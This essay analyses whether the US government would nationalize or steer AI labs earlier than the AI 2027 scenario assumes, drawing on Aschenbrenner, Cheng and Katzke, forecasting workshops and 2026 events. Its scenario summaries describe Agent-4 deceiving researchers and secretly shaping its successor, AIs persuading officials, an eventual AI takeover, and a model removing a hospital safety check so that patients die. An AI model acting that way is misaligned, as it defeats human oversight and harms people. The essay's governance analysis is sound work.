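# Would governments nationalize AI sooner than AI 2027 assumes?

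## What the US government does in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (2025) is a month-by-month forecast, written as a story, of how a private American company might build superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms the best humans at every cognitive task. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. He made the forecast with Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style. The team started at the present day and wrote one period at a time, asking "what would happen next", until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started over, many times. They also credit about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out a crisis, and feedback from more than 100 people. They mean the scenario as a prediction, not as advice. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested treating it as roughly an 80th-percentile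 fast case, because the team's median dates were later.

Critics argue that a real US government would see much earlier than the one in AI 2027 that a single company was about to acquire decisive power, and would take far more control of that company. FutureSearch, a forecasting firm that studied the models behind AI 2027, expected AI that codes better than any human to arrive later than AI 2027 predicts, partly because it thought governments would intervene.

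"Nationalization" can mean different things, and The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that the term "can obscure as much as it clarifies". Total nationalization means that the state takes full ownership and control of a company or industry. Soft nationalization means that the state gains control gradually, through contracts, security rules, orders or shareholdings, while the company stays at least partly private. A government can gain extensive control this way without nationalizing the company on any particular day.

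"Sooner" is ambiguous too. It can mean at an earlier date than in the scenario, or when AI is less capable than in the scenario. The two differ if AI progress runs slower or faster than the scenario assumes. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the organization behind the scenario, estimated that real progress in 2025 ran at about 58–66% of the scenario's pace. If that pace held, October 2027 would bring roughly the AI that the scenario places in late 2026. A government that took control in October 2027 would then be on schedule by the calendar but almost a year early by capability. This is only an illustration, because the estimate covers 2025 alone. Capability still seems the better measure for the objection, since critics expect officials to react to what AI can do, whatever the year.

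### From a contract to wiretaps

In late 2026, the Department of Defense begins to contract directly with OpenBrain, the fictional company that leads the field, for cyber operations, data analysis and research. This is the government's first formal tie to the company. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues specify an Other Transaction Authority agreement, a flexible contract outside the ordinary procurement rules, with a DX rating, which marks the Pentagon's most urgent orders. They are "not at all confident" that this arrangement is the most likely one and chose it to have something concrete. The contract is public, but OpenBrain does not emphasize it, and bureaucracy slows the work. In the web edition, the department is already "scaling up" such contracts at this point, which implies a slightly earlier start. Much of the government's later control comes through additions to this contract.

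By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, a model that triples the speed of the company's algorithmic research. OpenBrain keeps the model from the public, but some of its staff, some executive branch officials and Chinese spies know the model's full capabilities. A footnote puts the numbers at 200 staff and 50 officials, of whom 15 work in the White House, 5 at the US AI Safety Institute and 10 each at the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the civilian cybersecurity agency.

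OpenBrain formally presents Agent-2 to the government in February out of self-interest. The executive is "basically the only actor that can stop them now", and might find out anyway. AI 2027 describes Congress and the courts as too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too far out of the loop. A friendly White House can also help the company by cutting red tape, overriding state laws or even slowing its competitors.

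Hacking catches the officials' attention because Agent-2 is only a little worse than the best human hackers, and thousands of copies can search for weaknesses at once. AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities, behind only that month's crisis. One cabinet official raises the possibility of nationalizing OpenBrain, but others think it premature. A staffer drafts a memo with options ranging from business as usual to full nationalization. The President defers to advisers from the tech industry, who warn that nationalization would destroy what makes OpenBrain valuable. He holds off and only adds security requirements to the company's contract.

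AI 2027 considers an early government takeover but forecasts that the President would decline it. In the scenario, he reads a memo on the option eight months before the crisis that ends the main story.

The new requirements come too late to stop China from stealing Agent-2's weights, the file of learned numbers that lets anyone with enough computing power run the model. OpenBrain detects the theft and tells the White House, which adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team. The President also authorizes cyberattacks on DeepCent, the fictional company leading China's AI effort, but they do little damage. In AI 2027, the theft makes the government more protective of OpenBrain. It could as easily have led officials to conclude, as a critic would expect, that a private company cannot keep such a model safe.

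In May the President and his advisers, who have now seen an early version of the next model, Agent-3, agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is probably imminent. They disagree about the implications and focus on security for now. The contract now requires everyone who works on OpenBrain's models to get a security clearance within two months. Some foreigners, people with suspect political views and staff sympathetic to AI safety are sidelined or fired, the last group because officials fear they might leak. Some of the same rules also apply to the trailing companies.

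In July, OpenBrain's competitors ask for immediate regulation to slow it down, but they fail because OpenBrain has the President's support. OpenBrain then releases a smaller model, Agent-3-mini, to the public. Outside testers have just found that, after extra training on public data, the model gives amateurs frighteningly good instructions for a biological weapon. The government believes that terrorists who obtained the weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilization. But the weights stay on OpenBrain's servers, where the model resists misuse, and no official blocks the release.

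In AI 2027, "the reality of the intelligence explosion hits the White House" in August, when AI is multiplying the pace of OpenBrain's research by 25. The administration tightens export controls on chips, orders OpenBrain to restrict its internet connections further and wiretaps its employees, which exposes the last Chinese spy. It also plans for a threat to America's lead. In that case, it could use the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the President direct private industry for national defense, to take the trailing companies' datacenters and give them to OpenBrain. AI 2027 acknowledges in a footnote that this would be a "huge political and legal nightmare" if the chief executives resisted, and suggests that the government might win their cooperation by including them in the project. The Pentagon draws up plans to strike Chinese datacenters. A much smaller group considers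 what to do if an AI escapes human control, and agrees with OpenBrain on an emergency shutdown system.

### The Oversight Committee and the two endings

None of this gives the government a say in how OpenBrain develops its AI. That changes in October 2027 because a whistleblower leaks a memo to the New York Times. In it, OpenBrain's safety researchers describe signs that Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human, is deceiving them and working against them. The public is furious, Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign leaders demand a pause.

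Even before the story breaks, the White House in AI 2027 is worried about a deceptive AI, a private company with too much power, and lost jobs. It amends the contract again to create the Oversight Committee, made up of several government employees and the company's leaders. Officials consider replacing the chief executive with someone they trust, but back down when the company's employees protest.

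The story divides when the committee decides whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4. In the race ending, it votes 6–4 to continue, and the company applies quick fixes that hide the problem. Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's own interests, and the committee, delighted with the results, grants Agent-5 more autonomy. The President rejects China's offer of large concessions in exchange for a pause. The government then deploys the AI throughout the military, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone. The government never nationalizes OpenBrain in this ending.

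In the slowdown ending, the same committee votes 6–4 the other way. Researchers gather proof that Agent-4 has been lying, shut it down and build a more transparent but weaker model. DeepCent is catching up, so in November the President negotiates with the heads of the other American AGI companies to protect OpenBrain's lead. They accept what AI 2027 calls "a form of soft nationalization". The President uses the DPA to shut down the AGI projects of the five leading rivals and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI-relevant computing power rises from 20% to 50%. The United States has about 70%, but the rest is too scattered to move or is needed for critical work. The deal depends on the consent of the rivals' leaders, who bring no lawsuits and accept token payments. In return, they and many of their staff join OpenBrain under a new structure.

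That structure gives the state real power. The enlarged committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President, and the whole committee must approve any change to the document that sets the AI's goals and rules. But OpenBrain is clearly still a company with shareholders, because three months later it is worth $10 trillion and can buy car factories with a small fraction of its stock. "Soft" is too mild a word for what happens to the five rivals, which lose their AGI projects outright.

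The two endings do not carry the same weight as forecasts. According to the web edition of *AI 2027*, its writers wrote the race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them, and then looked for the likeliest route from the same branch point to a future in which humans stay in control. The only US action that *AI 2027* labels nationalization is therefore in the ending they found less plausible. Someone who thinks a DPA consolidation is the default outcome disagrees with them about how likely it is, as well as when it would happen.

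### How far "hands-off" is fair

Accounts of *AI 2027* differ on whether the US government nationalizes AI. Inference Magazine's reviewer wrote that each government in the arms race "nationalises" its efforts. In his announcement for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that the US government takes notice in early 2027 and makes the companies something like defense contractors, without fully nationalizing them. He expected hacking to be the trigger. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, he predicted "intense pressure for government to step in" once AI masters cyberwarfare, and compared the companies' likely status to that of uranium miners.

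Alexander's description fits the text better. A government that vets a company's staff, taps their phones, places its own people on the security team and restricts the company's internet connections is not leaving it alone. Under the broad definition, soft nationalization has begun by February 2027 and continues through both endings, although AI 2027 uses the term only for the DPA deal.

The charge holds for the direction of OpenBrain's research. Until October, nearly everything the government does either guards the company's secrets or helps it stay ahead. Officials do not slow the work, block a release, or support the rivals who want regulation. The main exception is the shutdown system, which comes from a small group planning for something it considers unlikely. According to a short summary on the AI 2027 website, the government wants "more control over OpenBrain" at the time of the theft,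 but in the full story that control is over security.

The Oversight Committee comes only eight months after the February briefing, but in that time the boost that AI gives to OpenBrain's research grows from threefold to about fiftyfold. If the government had demanded a role in February, it would have been supervising a model slightly worse at hacking than the best humans. By October, it is supervising a model that OpenBrain itself can barely follow.

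In the same scenario, China's leader, who until then distrusted software companies, begins nationalizing Chinese AI research in mid-2026, about sixteen months before the American DPA deal. AI is also far less capable at that point. The best American model speeds up research by only 50%, and China's models are about six months behind it. Nationalization starts with an order that companies share information and grows over a year until the best researchers have merged into a collective under DeepCent. The collective starts with almost half of China's AI-relevant computing power and has nearly all of it by August 2027. More than 80% of new chips go to a secure zone beside a nuclear power plant.

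AI 2027 therefore accepts that a government might nationalize AI while systems are still quite modest. China differs from the US mostly in its position. It has about 12% of the world's AI-relevant computing power, it is falling behind, and its one advantage is that it can pool everything it has. The American plan to seize datacenters is likewise meant for when the US lead is in danger, and in the slowdown ending the President acts on it only when China is closing the gap. The theft of Agent-2 fits this pattern less well, since it brings China much closer and the US does not consolidate in response, but OpenBrain remains ahead afterwards. By the scenario's logic, an American government that believed it was losing in 2026 would have had the same reason as China to centralize that year.

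## How soon officials would see what is happening

A government can take charge of superintelligence early only if its officials see it coming. The best-known forecast that the US government would see it and act was published in June 2024, ten months before AI 2027. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the United States would have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He described his main claim as a prediction, though he also thinks the country needs such a project.

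### Aschenbrenner's forecast

In Aschenbrenner's account, officials take notice because the evidence becomes too public to ignore. He expected AI to earn big technology companies more than $100 billion a year by 2025 or 2026, and to beat people with PhDs at raw problem-solving. By 2027 or 2028, AI agents would start to automate software engineering and other office work. Scientists, executives and officials would gradually agree that AGI was close. He also expected a frightening demonstration at some point, perhaps an AI that helps novices make biological weapons or hacks critical systems on its own. He thinks the discovery of Chinese spies inside the labs is fairly likely to be a major reason officials take notice. He expected the mood in Washington to turn somber around 2026 or 2027.

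He does not expect officials to notice quickly. In early March 2020 almost nobody in power took covid seriously, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. The government took longer to act on the atomic bomb. After Einstein's letter to the President in 1939, it formed a committee on uranium, but the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000. When a British government report concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, the American committee ignored it for months. The full-scale effort began only that December.

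Aschenbrenner argues that the government could not leave superintelligence to a startup. No private company could keep out Chinese intelligence once stealing the model became China's top priority, so the state would have to vet and monitor the researchers and guard the datacenters. A chief executive with sole command of superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. Safety would also require quick, hard decisions, such as whether to delay a training run by three months while China may be racing ahead. He thinks ordinary regulation is too slow for such decisions.

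These are mostly reasons why a government should step in. Aschenbrenner turns them into a prediction by assuming that officials will find them compelling once they take superintelligence seriously. But in his history of the atomic bomb, more than two years passed between the warning and the full-scale effort. In AI 2027, less than a year separates the government's first briefing on Agent-2 from superintelligence.

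Aschenbrenner expects the government to control the Project, his name for a national effort to build AGI, whatever its legal form. It "doesn't need to look like literal nationalization", he wrote, although it might. The labs could work with the Defense Department as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or form a joint venture with the government and the big cloud companies. He expects the labs to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars, and a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

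| | Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | AI 2027, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Washington becomes alarmed | 2026 or 2027 | February 2027 (hacking), August 2027 (superintelligence) |
| Government joins in running the work | 2027 or 2028 | October 2027 |
| Intelligence explosion under way | 2028 or 2029 | During 2027 |
| Superintelligence | By 2030 | December 2027 |

The two forecasts give nearly the same date. Aschenbrenner's "27/28" is no earlier than October 2027, AI 2027's date for the Oversight Committee. In one sentence he extends the range to include late 2026, but it is now late 2026 and the leading labs are still separate companies. The forecasts differ more on how much control the government takes. Aschenbrenner expects a merged national project, while AI 2027 describes a committee on which OpenBrain's executives keep their seats.

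Measured by AI capability, The Project does start somewhat sooner than the Oversight Committee. It starts about a year before the intelligence explosion, the phase in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, whereas the committee starts in the middle of one. But Aschenbrenner leaves open whether the government will catch on a couple of years before the explosion or only once it has begun.

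Officials who saw AGI coming might still not want a Manhattan Project. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, argues that the bomb is a poor model for most military technology. To keep AGI from China, the United States would need to find a hard step in building it that it could stop China from reproducing. The software that developers build around models to make them more capable is a bad candidate, because it has been cheap and easy to make.

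### Why officials in AI 2027 wake late

Aschenbrenner expects the evidence to accumulate in public. In AI 2027, only the company and its circle of about 50 officials see the most important evidence, and the public sees nothing comparable until July. As late as May, most academics, politicians, government employees and journalists underestimate the pace of progress, partly because so few people have access to the best models and partly because superintelligence "sounds like science fiction".

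In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues explain why they expect the second problem to last. They write that many things that sounded like science fiction have come true in the past decade, but respectable opinion seems to shift just fast enough to stay slightly ahead of what already exists. Their example is an essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei predicted "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and a century of technological progress in a decade, yet wrote that people who expect something even crazier need to "touch grass". They predict that important people will still be talking this way when the geniuses exist.

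Even officials with access can easily think of AI as just a good personal assistant while it only doubles or triples the speed of OpenBrain's research. By August 2027, it is much more obvious that AIs are doing most of the work.

The AI Futures Project writes on its *About Us* page that it thinks major government intervention is unlikely before someone builds an automated research engineer, which happens around spring 2027 in the scenario. After that, it expects governments to "consider extreme moves". The team has run more than 30 rounds of its tabletop exercise, and in some of them governments are "asleep at the wheel" to the end. But the exercise cannot show whether a government would have stepped in before April 2027, because it starts then. By that point, an American company already has an AI that outperforms the best human programmers, and China has already stolen it.

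Kokotajlo addressed this most directly in an April 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A Washington journalist had just told Patel that members of Congress were unaware even of the possibility of stronger AI. Patel asked why a President who saw an impressive AI worker would conclude that superintelligence was coming, and not just a better AI worker two years later. Kokotajlo said the team was uncertain, but they expected the government to become far more alert during 2027, as the companies automated their research, partly because "the company deliberately decides to wake up the president". He thought a company could probably keep the President in the dark, but if a whistleblower then told him, he might crack down hard and nationalize the company. If the company alarmed him on purpose, Kokotajlo thought, it could use that to win his support.

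Patel worried that officials would be slower than AI 2027 assumes. Kokotajlo and his coauthors do not seem to have replied directly to the opposite objection, that officials would be faster. Based on these other statements, they might reply that the leading company largely decides what the White House knows. Until AI automates research, officials could dismiss most of the evidence. After that, the company would present the news in the way that suits it, so that alarmed officials would support the company instead of taking it over. This argument depends on the company keeping its secrets. It is much weaker if the company announces what its model can do, or if several companies reach the same point at once.

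Alexander, who expected hacking to be the trigger, said in the same interview that by the time the government woke up to superintelligence, it would already be "pretty cozy" with the companies. He thought officials would become alarmed in two stages. Writing in Astral Codex Ten, he gave three reasons why hacking would frighten people before bioterrorism: AI was improving especially fast at coding, hacking needs no laboratory supplies, and there are more hackers than would-be terrorists. He saw an advantage in this order, because governments would have to face hard security questions over hacking and might have some rules in place by the time AI could help make biological weapons.

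### Washington's reaction to Claude Mythos Preview

Events in the spring of 2026 tested Alexander's prediction. On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but released it only to a select group of companies and organizations because of what Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called its "frightening cyber capabilities". OpenBrain also keeps Agent-2 from the public, but unlike OpenBrain, Anthropic told the public that its model existed and why it was dangerous.

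Senior officials reacted to Anthropic's Mythos model within days. According to Enterprise DNA's *Anthropic CEO Meets White House Over Mythos AI*, a brief second-hand account, the Federal Reserve and the Treasury summoned the heads of the biggest American banks about a week before Amodei visited the White House. On April 17 he met Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary. Both sides tried to keep the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic out of the meeting. According to Arab News' *White House and Anthropic CEO discuss working together*, the White House called the talks "productive and constructive" and promised similar ones with other leading AI companies. In September, Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026) cited people familiar with internal discussions who described days of round-the-clock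 alarm among senior officials over the model. That report is also second-hand, but it is consistent with how quickly the meetings took place.

Officials were not all equally alarmed. When reporters asked President Trump about the April meeting, he said "I have no idea", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026). This may mean little, but in AI 2027 the President personally weighs his options in the month of the briefing. The White House was already moving to give federal agencies access to Mythos, but two months later agency technology leaders still lacked clear direction on how to get and use the model, according to Kelley and DiMolfetta's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (2026).

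That same week, the government took a much harder line. *White House Bars Foreign Nationals From Anthropic's 'Mythos' AI* (Day, 2026) reported on June 13 that the government had barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and that the company said it would disable both for all customers. By July 1 the government had lifted the controls because Anthropic had added more safeguards. *Security expert* (Crilly, 2026) reported that day that one expert considered the company's warnings "pure hype", so people still disagreed about how real the danger was.

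AI 2027 describes no alarm in Washington until the briefing on Agent-2 in February 2027. OpenBrain's Agent-1 is already a good hacker in late 2025, but the company reassures the government that the model will refuse malicious requests. AI 2027 also predicts, in a footnote, that in early 2026 AI will match a top professional team on hacking tasks that take such teams four hours. The critics look right on this point, since real officials responded sooner and, by June, more forcefully.

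The episode also supports part of the scenario's reasoning. Hacking came first, as Alexander predicted, and the news came from the company. He later credited AI 2027 with predicting "something like the fight over Fable" in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026). That credit is fair for the cause of the fight but much less so for its course, because in the scenario the White House sides with the leading company and no official blocks the release of Agent-3-mini.

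### Sooner by the calendar, and by capability

Officials took notice in April 2026, ten months earlier than the February 2027 date in AI 2027. Whether they also did so at an earlier stage of AI capability depends on which capability one measures.

Real officials reacted to AI hacking at about the level of ability that AI 2027 predicted, but that ability arrived early. In the scenario, officials take notice when a model is nearly as good as the best human hackers and its developer thinks it too dangerous to release. Mythos Preview seems broadly comparable to that model.

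For AI research, the ability that drives the rest of the story, the answer appears to be yes. This depends on when AI might take over the research completely, which the AI 2027 team has re-estimated several times. When they published the scenario, 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI, though not their median. In July 2025 they moved their median forecast for an AI that codes better than any human back by a year and a half. In *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, an interview recorded that September, Kokotajlo argued that AGI could arrive by 2029.

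Then coding agents improved faster than the team expected. Kokotajlo had thought that automating coding would require AI that could complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a person three years. In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project reported that he now thought tasks that take one year would probably be enough. By July 2026 his median forecast for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

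In the scenario, an AI that can do all the thinking involved in AI research arrives in August 2027, six months after the February briefing. On Kokotajlo's July 2026 median, officials would have about 32 months between their first scare, the announcement of Mythos Preview, and the equivalent AI. His median could easily move again, but the real warning time is already longer than the scenario's, because eight months have passed since the April announcement and AI has not yet fully automated AI research.

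### From hacking to superintelligence

In April 2026, officials were mainly worried about hacking of banks and government networks. They could take those risks very seriously and still regard Mythos as only a dangerous tool, without seeing it as a warning about superintelligence. The officials in AI 2027 have a similar view of AI in February, six months before they grasp what is happening to AI research.

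There are some signs that the idea of superintelligence also reached Washington early. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) mentions that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". Vice President Vance has read AI 2027, according to 80,000 Hours, so someone very senior has known the scenario's argument since long before any model could do what it describes. These facts undercut the claim that nobody important would have heard of superintelligence. They do not establish that the administration expected it, because the commission's recommendation may not have changed what the White House believed and Vance may not have accepted the forecast.

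Kokotajlo has changed his view of the government somewhat. When 80,000 Hours asked him in July 2026 how events compared with his expectations, he said that a year or two earlier he would have described governance as going worse than he expected and alignment as going better, but that now he would say almost the opposite. He took some hope from the Trump administration's battles with Anthropic, because they showed that the leading company had not captured the administration as OpenBrain does in AI 2027. The administration seemed "more willing to bring the foot down on the companies than I expected". Plan A, the scenario his team published earlier that month, is poor evidence of this change, because he told Lawfare that it is a recommendation and "deliberately a bit optimistic about the choices made by the government".

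He changed his mind about how willing officials are to act, and only indirectly about how soon they notice. He also mentioned that senators and congressmen were starting to talk about the risk of losing control of AI. But he called all of these changes slight, and thought events were still roughly on the path that AI 2027 describes. He suggested that the administration's toughness might be partly due to personalities, and that if OpenAI had been in the lead, it might have captured the administration.

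## Whether they would take the companies over or steer them

Officials who take the danger seriously still have to decide how much control they want. In AI 2027, industry advisers talk the President out of nationalizing OpenBrain in February 2027, warning him not to kill "the goose that lays the golden eggs". The advisers have an obvious interest in that answer, but they could still be right. Much of OpenBrain's value lies in a small number of researchers who can resign, and a government agency would struggle to replace them quickly. In October, officials in the scenario consider replacing the chief executive but back down when employees protest.

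A botched takeover would set research back more the later it happens. Suppose it stops research for two months. In February, when Agent-2 triples the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic research, the company would lose about as much progress as its staff could make in six months without AI. In August, when AI multiplies the pace by 25, it would lose more than four years of such progress. If the President mainly wants to stay ahead of China, he has more reason to leave the company alone as the year goes on.

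By August the AIs also do most of the research, so resignations matter less, and a smaller crew could keep the model and the datacenters running. A private owner could do more damage with the model by then, too. It is hard to say when the benefits of a takeover would start to outweigh the risks, but an administration that expected to want control eventually would do best to take it early, while mistakes would do less harm. The President in AI 2027 doesn't take control in February because he does not yet believe that superintelligence is coming.

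The advisers' argument also applies only to the leading company. A government could accept it and still shut down the others. In the scenario, centralization strengthens DeepCent in China and, in the slowdown ending, OpenBrain in the United States.

In June 2026, the real administration briefly banned foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models. The ban showed that officials would interrupt a leading company's business, and accept some damage to it, to get a specific change. That is far from wanting to own the company, and they never took over running it.

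### A captured government

The AI 2027 team does not defend the President's choice. In a comment on *AGI probably not 2027*, a critique of the scenario, an AI 2027 author replied to a complaint that the scenario flatters Trump and Vance. The author wrote that many people mistakenly think it shows competent government action, when in the team's opinion it shows an "incompetent, bumbling government being captured and bowled over by corporate lobbyists and CEOs". The author thought this was definitely true of the race ending and largely true even of the slowdown ending.

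This is a good answer to the objection that a sensible government would do better, since the team agrees, but it is weaker against the objection that the real government would, because capture is itself a prediction that needs evidence. AI 2027 offers a plausible mechanism: the President's advisers come from the industry, OpenBrain chooses when to brief him, and he needs the company to beat China. But a single company will find it harder to capture the White House if it has several close rivals with their own lobbyists. Kokotajlo accepted in July 2026 that the administration's fights with Anthropic did not look like capture by the leading company.

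Later in the scenario, AIs do the lobbying. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had argued that people could build defenses against a hostile superintelligence, and the discussion turned to whether the US military would rely on one company's AI. Lukas Finnveden, a commenter, thought the government might well want several suppliers. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that the United States could build up its forces in a way that would be safe even if none of OpenBrain's AIs could be trusted. But he predicted that it would not do so, because the precautions would slow it down in its race with China, officials would already have decided in late 2027 that the AIs were safe, and the AIs would be superhuman at politics and persuasion.

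That may explain why nobody reins in OpenBrain in 2028, but not why the President declines to act in February 2027, when the company's best model is good at hacking but not exceptional at politics. To explain the earlier decision, the team has to rely on ordinary human lobbying. Kokotajlo also imagines that in 2028 the leading companies absorb, partner with or crush their competitors, even in the race ending, where the text does not mention a merger. The industry could then become a single enterprise without the government deciding that it should.

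Séb Krier, who works at an AI lab and used to work for the UK government, has a more basic doubt about the team's politics. When he criticized Plan A, the team's scenario of what governments should do, he passed on a complaint from the writer Fleetingbits that AI 2027 contained many incorrect predictions and "theories of government". He added that people in the AI safety community assess their own political track record very selectively.

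The team reprinted this passage in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* but replied only to Krier's comments on scenarios as a format. They defended detailed planning and said they wished they had separated description from recommendation more clearly. They did not answer the charge about government, but as Krier reported it, the charge does not identify a particular mistake, so it is hard to know what a good answer would have been.

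Elsewhere in the exchange, Krier warned that Plan A would hand the state the tools of repression. The team replied that the President can already "hijack a company" under the DPA whenever he pleases, or destroy its revenue by blocking its models with export controls. One commenter objected that such moves use up a lot of political capital and might fail in court. If the team is right, the restraint in AI 2027 depends almost entirely on what the President wants, which makes the theory of government more important.

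Krier described Plan A as "de facto" nationalization, and the same commenter agreed with him. The team denies this. In Plan A, regulators ban the most dangerous kinds of research and force companies to publish their research methods, but the companies remain private. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues that this openness would make it harder for the government to bully the companies. So the government that the team describes as acting well intervenes much earlier and more firmly than the one in AI 2027, but still does not take the companies over.

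### When the leader has close rivals

The US government does more in Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published on its blog in January 2026. The scenario keeps AI 2027's dates but gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors, Elaris Labs and NeuroMorph, which begin 2027 only a month behind.

Competition pushes all three companies to sell powerful models early, and unemployment jumps. Then a NeuroMorph model updates the software that dispenses medication in a network of hospitals. The model removes a safety check to make the software faster, and four intensive-care patients die. The White House assigns more federal staff to oversee each company. Congress requires the companies to give the Department of Energy the weights of their best models for security testing, and approves $1.5 billion for research on understanding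 and controlling AI.

In October, after the leak about Agent-4, the President orders OpenBrain's and Elaris's models to test each other under the department's supervision. The results are ambiguous, but he decides that Agent-4 is more likely than not working against its makers and orders OpenBrain to shut it down. In November, US intelligence learns that China has moved ahead. The President uses the DPA to sell most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris and sets up an Oversight Committee like the one in AI 2027.

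In this version the golden-eggs argument no longer protects the leading company, because the President can shut down OpenBrain's best model and still have Elaris's. This choice seems more relevant to the real industry, which has several companies near the front, than the one he faces in AI 2027. But each company can tell him that its competitors will pull ahead if he restrains it alone.

Veld's scenario is only limited evidence that a real government would behave this way. Veld assumed from the start that the government would respond "somewhat more competently" than in AI 2027, so the competition is not the only reason for its competence. One reader thought four hospital deaths would be in the news for a day and then forgotten. Kokotajlo found the run of international crises followed by a grand treaty a bit too fast and too optimistic, though he said similar things happen quite often in the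 team's tabletop exercises.

Even here, consolidation comes no sooner than in AI 2027. The DPA order arrives in November 2027, the same month as the deal in the slowdown ending. The government's only additional steps before then are inspectors, compulsory tests and an order to shut down one model. Veld says the development of Elaris's model was "nationalized", but company leaders still sit on the committee that makes the important decisions.

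### Forecasts of the form control would take

Cheng and Katzke (2024) proposed soft nationalization as an alternative to forecasts like Aschenbrenner's Project. They expect the government to add controls one at a time as its security worries grow, and to resort to total nationalization only if all else fails. They list thirteen groups of policy levers. One mild lever would require companies to report large training runs. Stronger levers include placing government inspectors permanently inside a lab, requiring government approval before a training run, and controlling boards and executives. Their precedent for the last is the 2008 rescue of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

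Cheng and Katzke give several reasons why officials would stop short of ownership. Some of the leading labs belong to companies worth more than a trillion dollars, which have built their long-term plans around AI. Taking only the lab would wreck those plans and provoke enormous legal and political resistance. American officials also tend to believe that competition produces innovation. Above all, Cheng and Katzke think the right mix of levers would satisfy the government's security concerns in nearly all cases, with much smaller drawbacks than a takeover.

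That last claim is persuasive for security, where officials know what they want and can write it into a contract, but less so for decisions about the AI itself. AI 2027's Oversight Committee resembles one of the levers on their list, a joint management committee of officials and executives. In the race ending, the committee keeps Agent-4 in use, partly because its members find the evidence hard to judge. Neither more formal control nor ownership would have solved that problem unless the government also had experts who could judge the evidence without relying on the company.

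If Cheng and Katzke are right about the form government control would take, AI 2027 is closer to the truth than a critic who expects Washington to seize the labs. Most of what the government does to OpenBrain could come from Cheng and Katzke's list of levers. But their model does not show that AI 2027 has the right timing. Because these levers are easier to use than a takeover, officials could use them earlier. Even officials who would never buy out a company might demand a say in its training runs a year sooner than the scenario allows.

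Cheng and Katzke deliberately avoided probabilities. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes an attempt to estimate some in a three-hour workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. The organizers asked who would build the first AI that makes research on AI algorithms ten times faster. In principle, a team using such a system would produce work as good in one week as a team without any AI released after 2022 would produce in ten. The forecasts assumed that someone in the United States would build it first, by 2035.

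A project counted as government-led only if the government both decided when to start and stop developing the model and acquired the finished model to use as it wished. Under this demanding definition, a project would still count as private if the White House received daily reports on a training run and could halt it, but let the company finish and deploy the model.

The workshop used the IDEA method ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate"), in which the organizers average participants' estimates, so nobody has to agree with the group. To help participants, the organizers had compiled 35 earlier American innovations, including the computer and the atomic bomb, and worked out how often the government had led the project. It had led 78% of megaprojects, 63% of ambitious science and engineering projects, 57% of technologies with both civilian and military uses, 40% of general-purpose technologies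 and 23% of past advances in AI. These base rates vary so much that the answer depends heavily on which group one thinks advanced AI belongs to.

On average, participants put the chance of a government-led project at 34%. The policy experts averaged 40% and the forecasters 28%. Participants also divided their estimates among five ways such a project could happen.

| How the government would lead | Average estimate |
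|---|---|
| It leads a consortium of labs | 14% |
| It hires a single private contractor | 9% |
| A government laboratory builds the system | 4% |
| It nationalizes a company partway through | 4% |
| It legally compels a company to build the system | 3% |

Consortia and contracts make up about two-thirds of the total. Participants thought the government would prefer less coercive arrangements, partly on principle and partly because it lacks in-house expertise and needs people from the private sector. Outright nationalization is a small possibility even among the cases where the government takes the lead. Participants gave a 46% chance that the military or intelligence agencies, rather than a civilian department, would control a government-led project if there were one.

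AI 2027 matches the outcome that participants in this forecast thought more likely than not, in which a company reaches the tenfold mark without the government in charge. OpenBrain's AI passes that mark at some point between February and August 2027, before the Oversight Committee exists. Some of the participants' reasons were similar to the team's. AI might develop too quickly for the government to organize a project, and a tenfold speedup in research would not grab attention the way a bomb test does.

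The critics can also find support in these numbers. A one-in-three chance is substantial, and participants thought the military threat from China could push the government to start a project. The definition also counts only projects fully led by the government, so development that counts as private could still be regulated far more heavily than OpenBrain is. By contrast, the forecasting site Metaculus gave only a 13% chance that a government project would develop "transformative AI", though the question was somewhat different.

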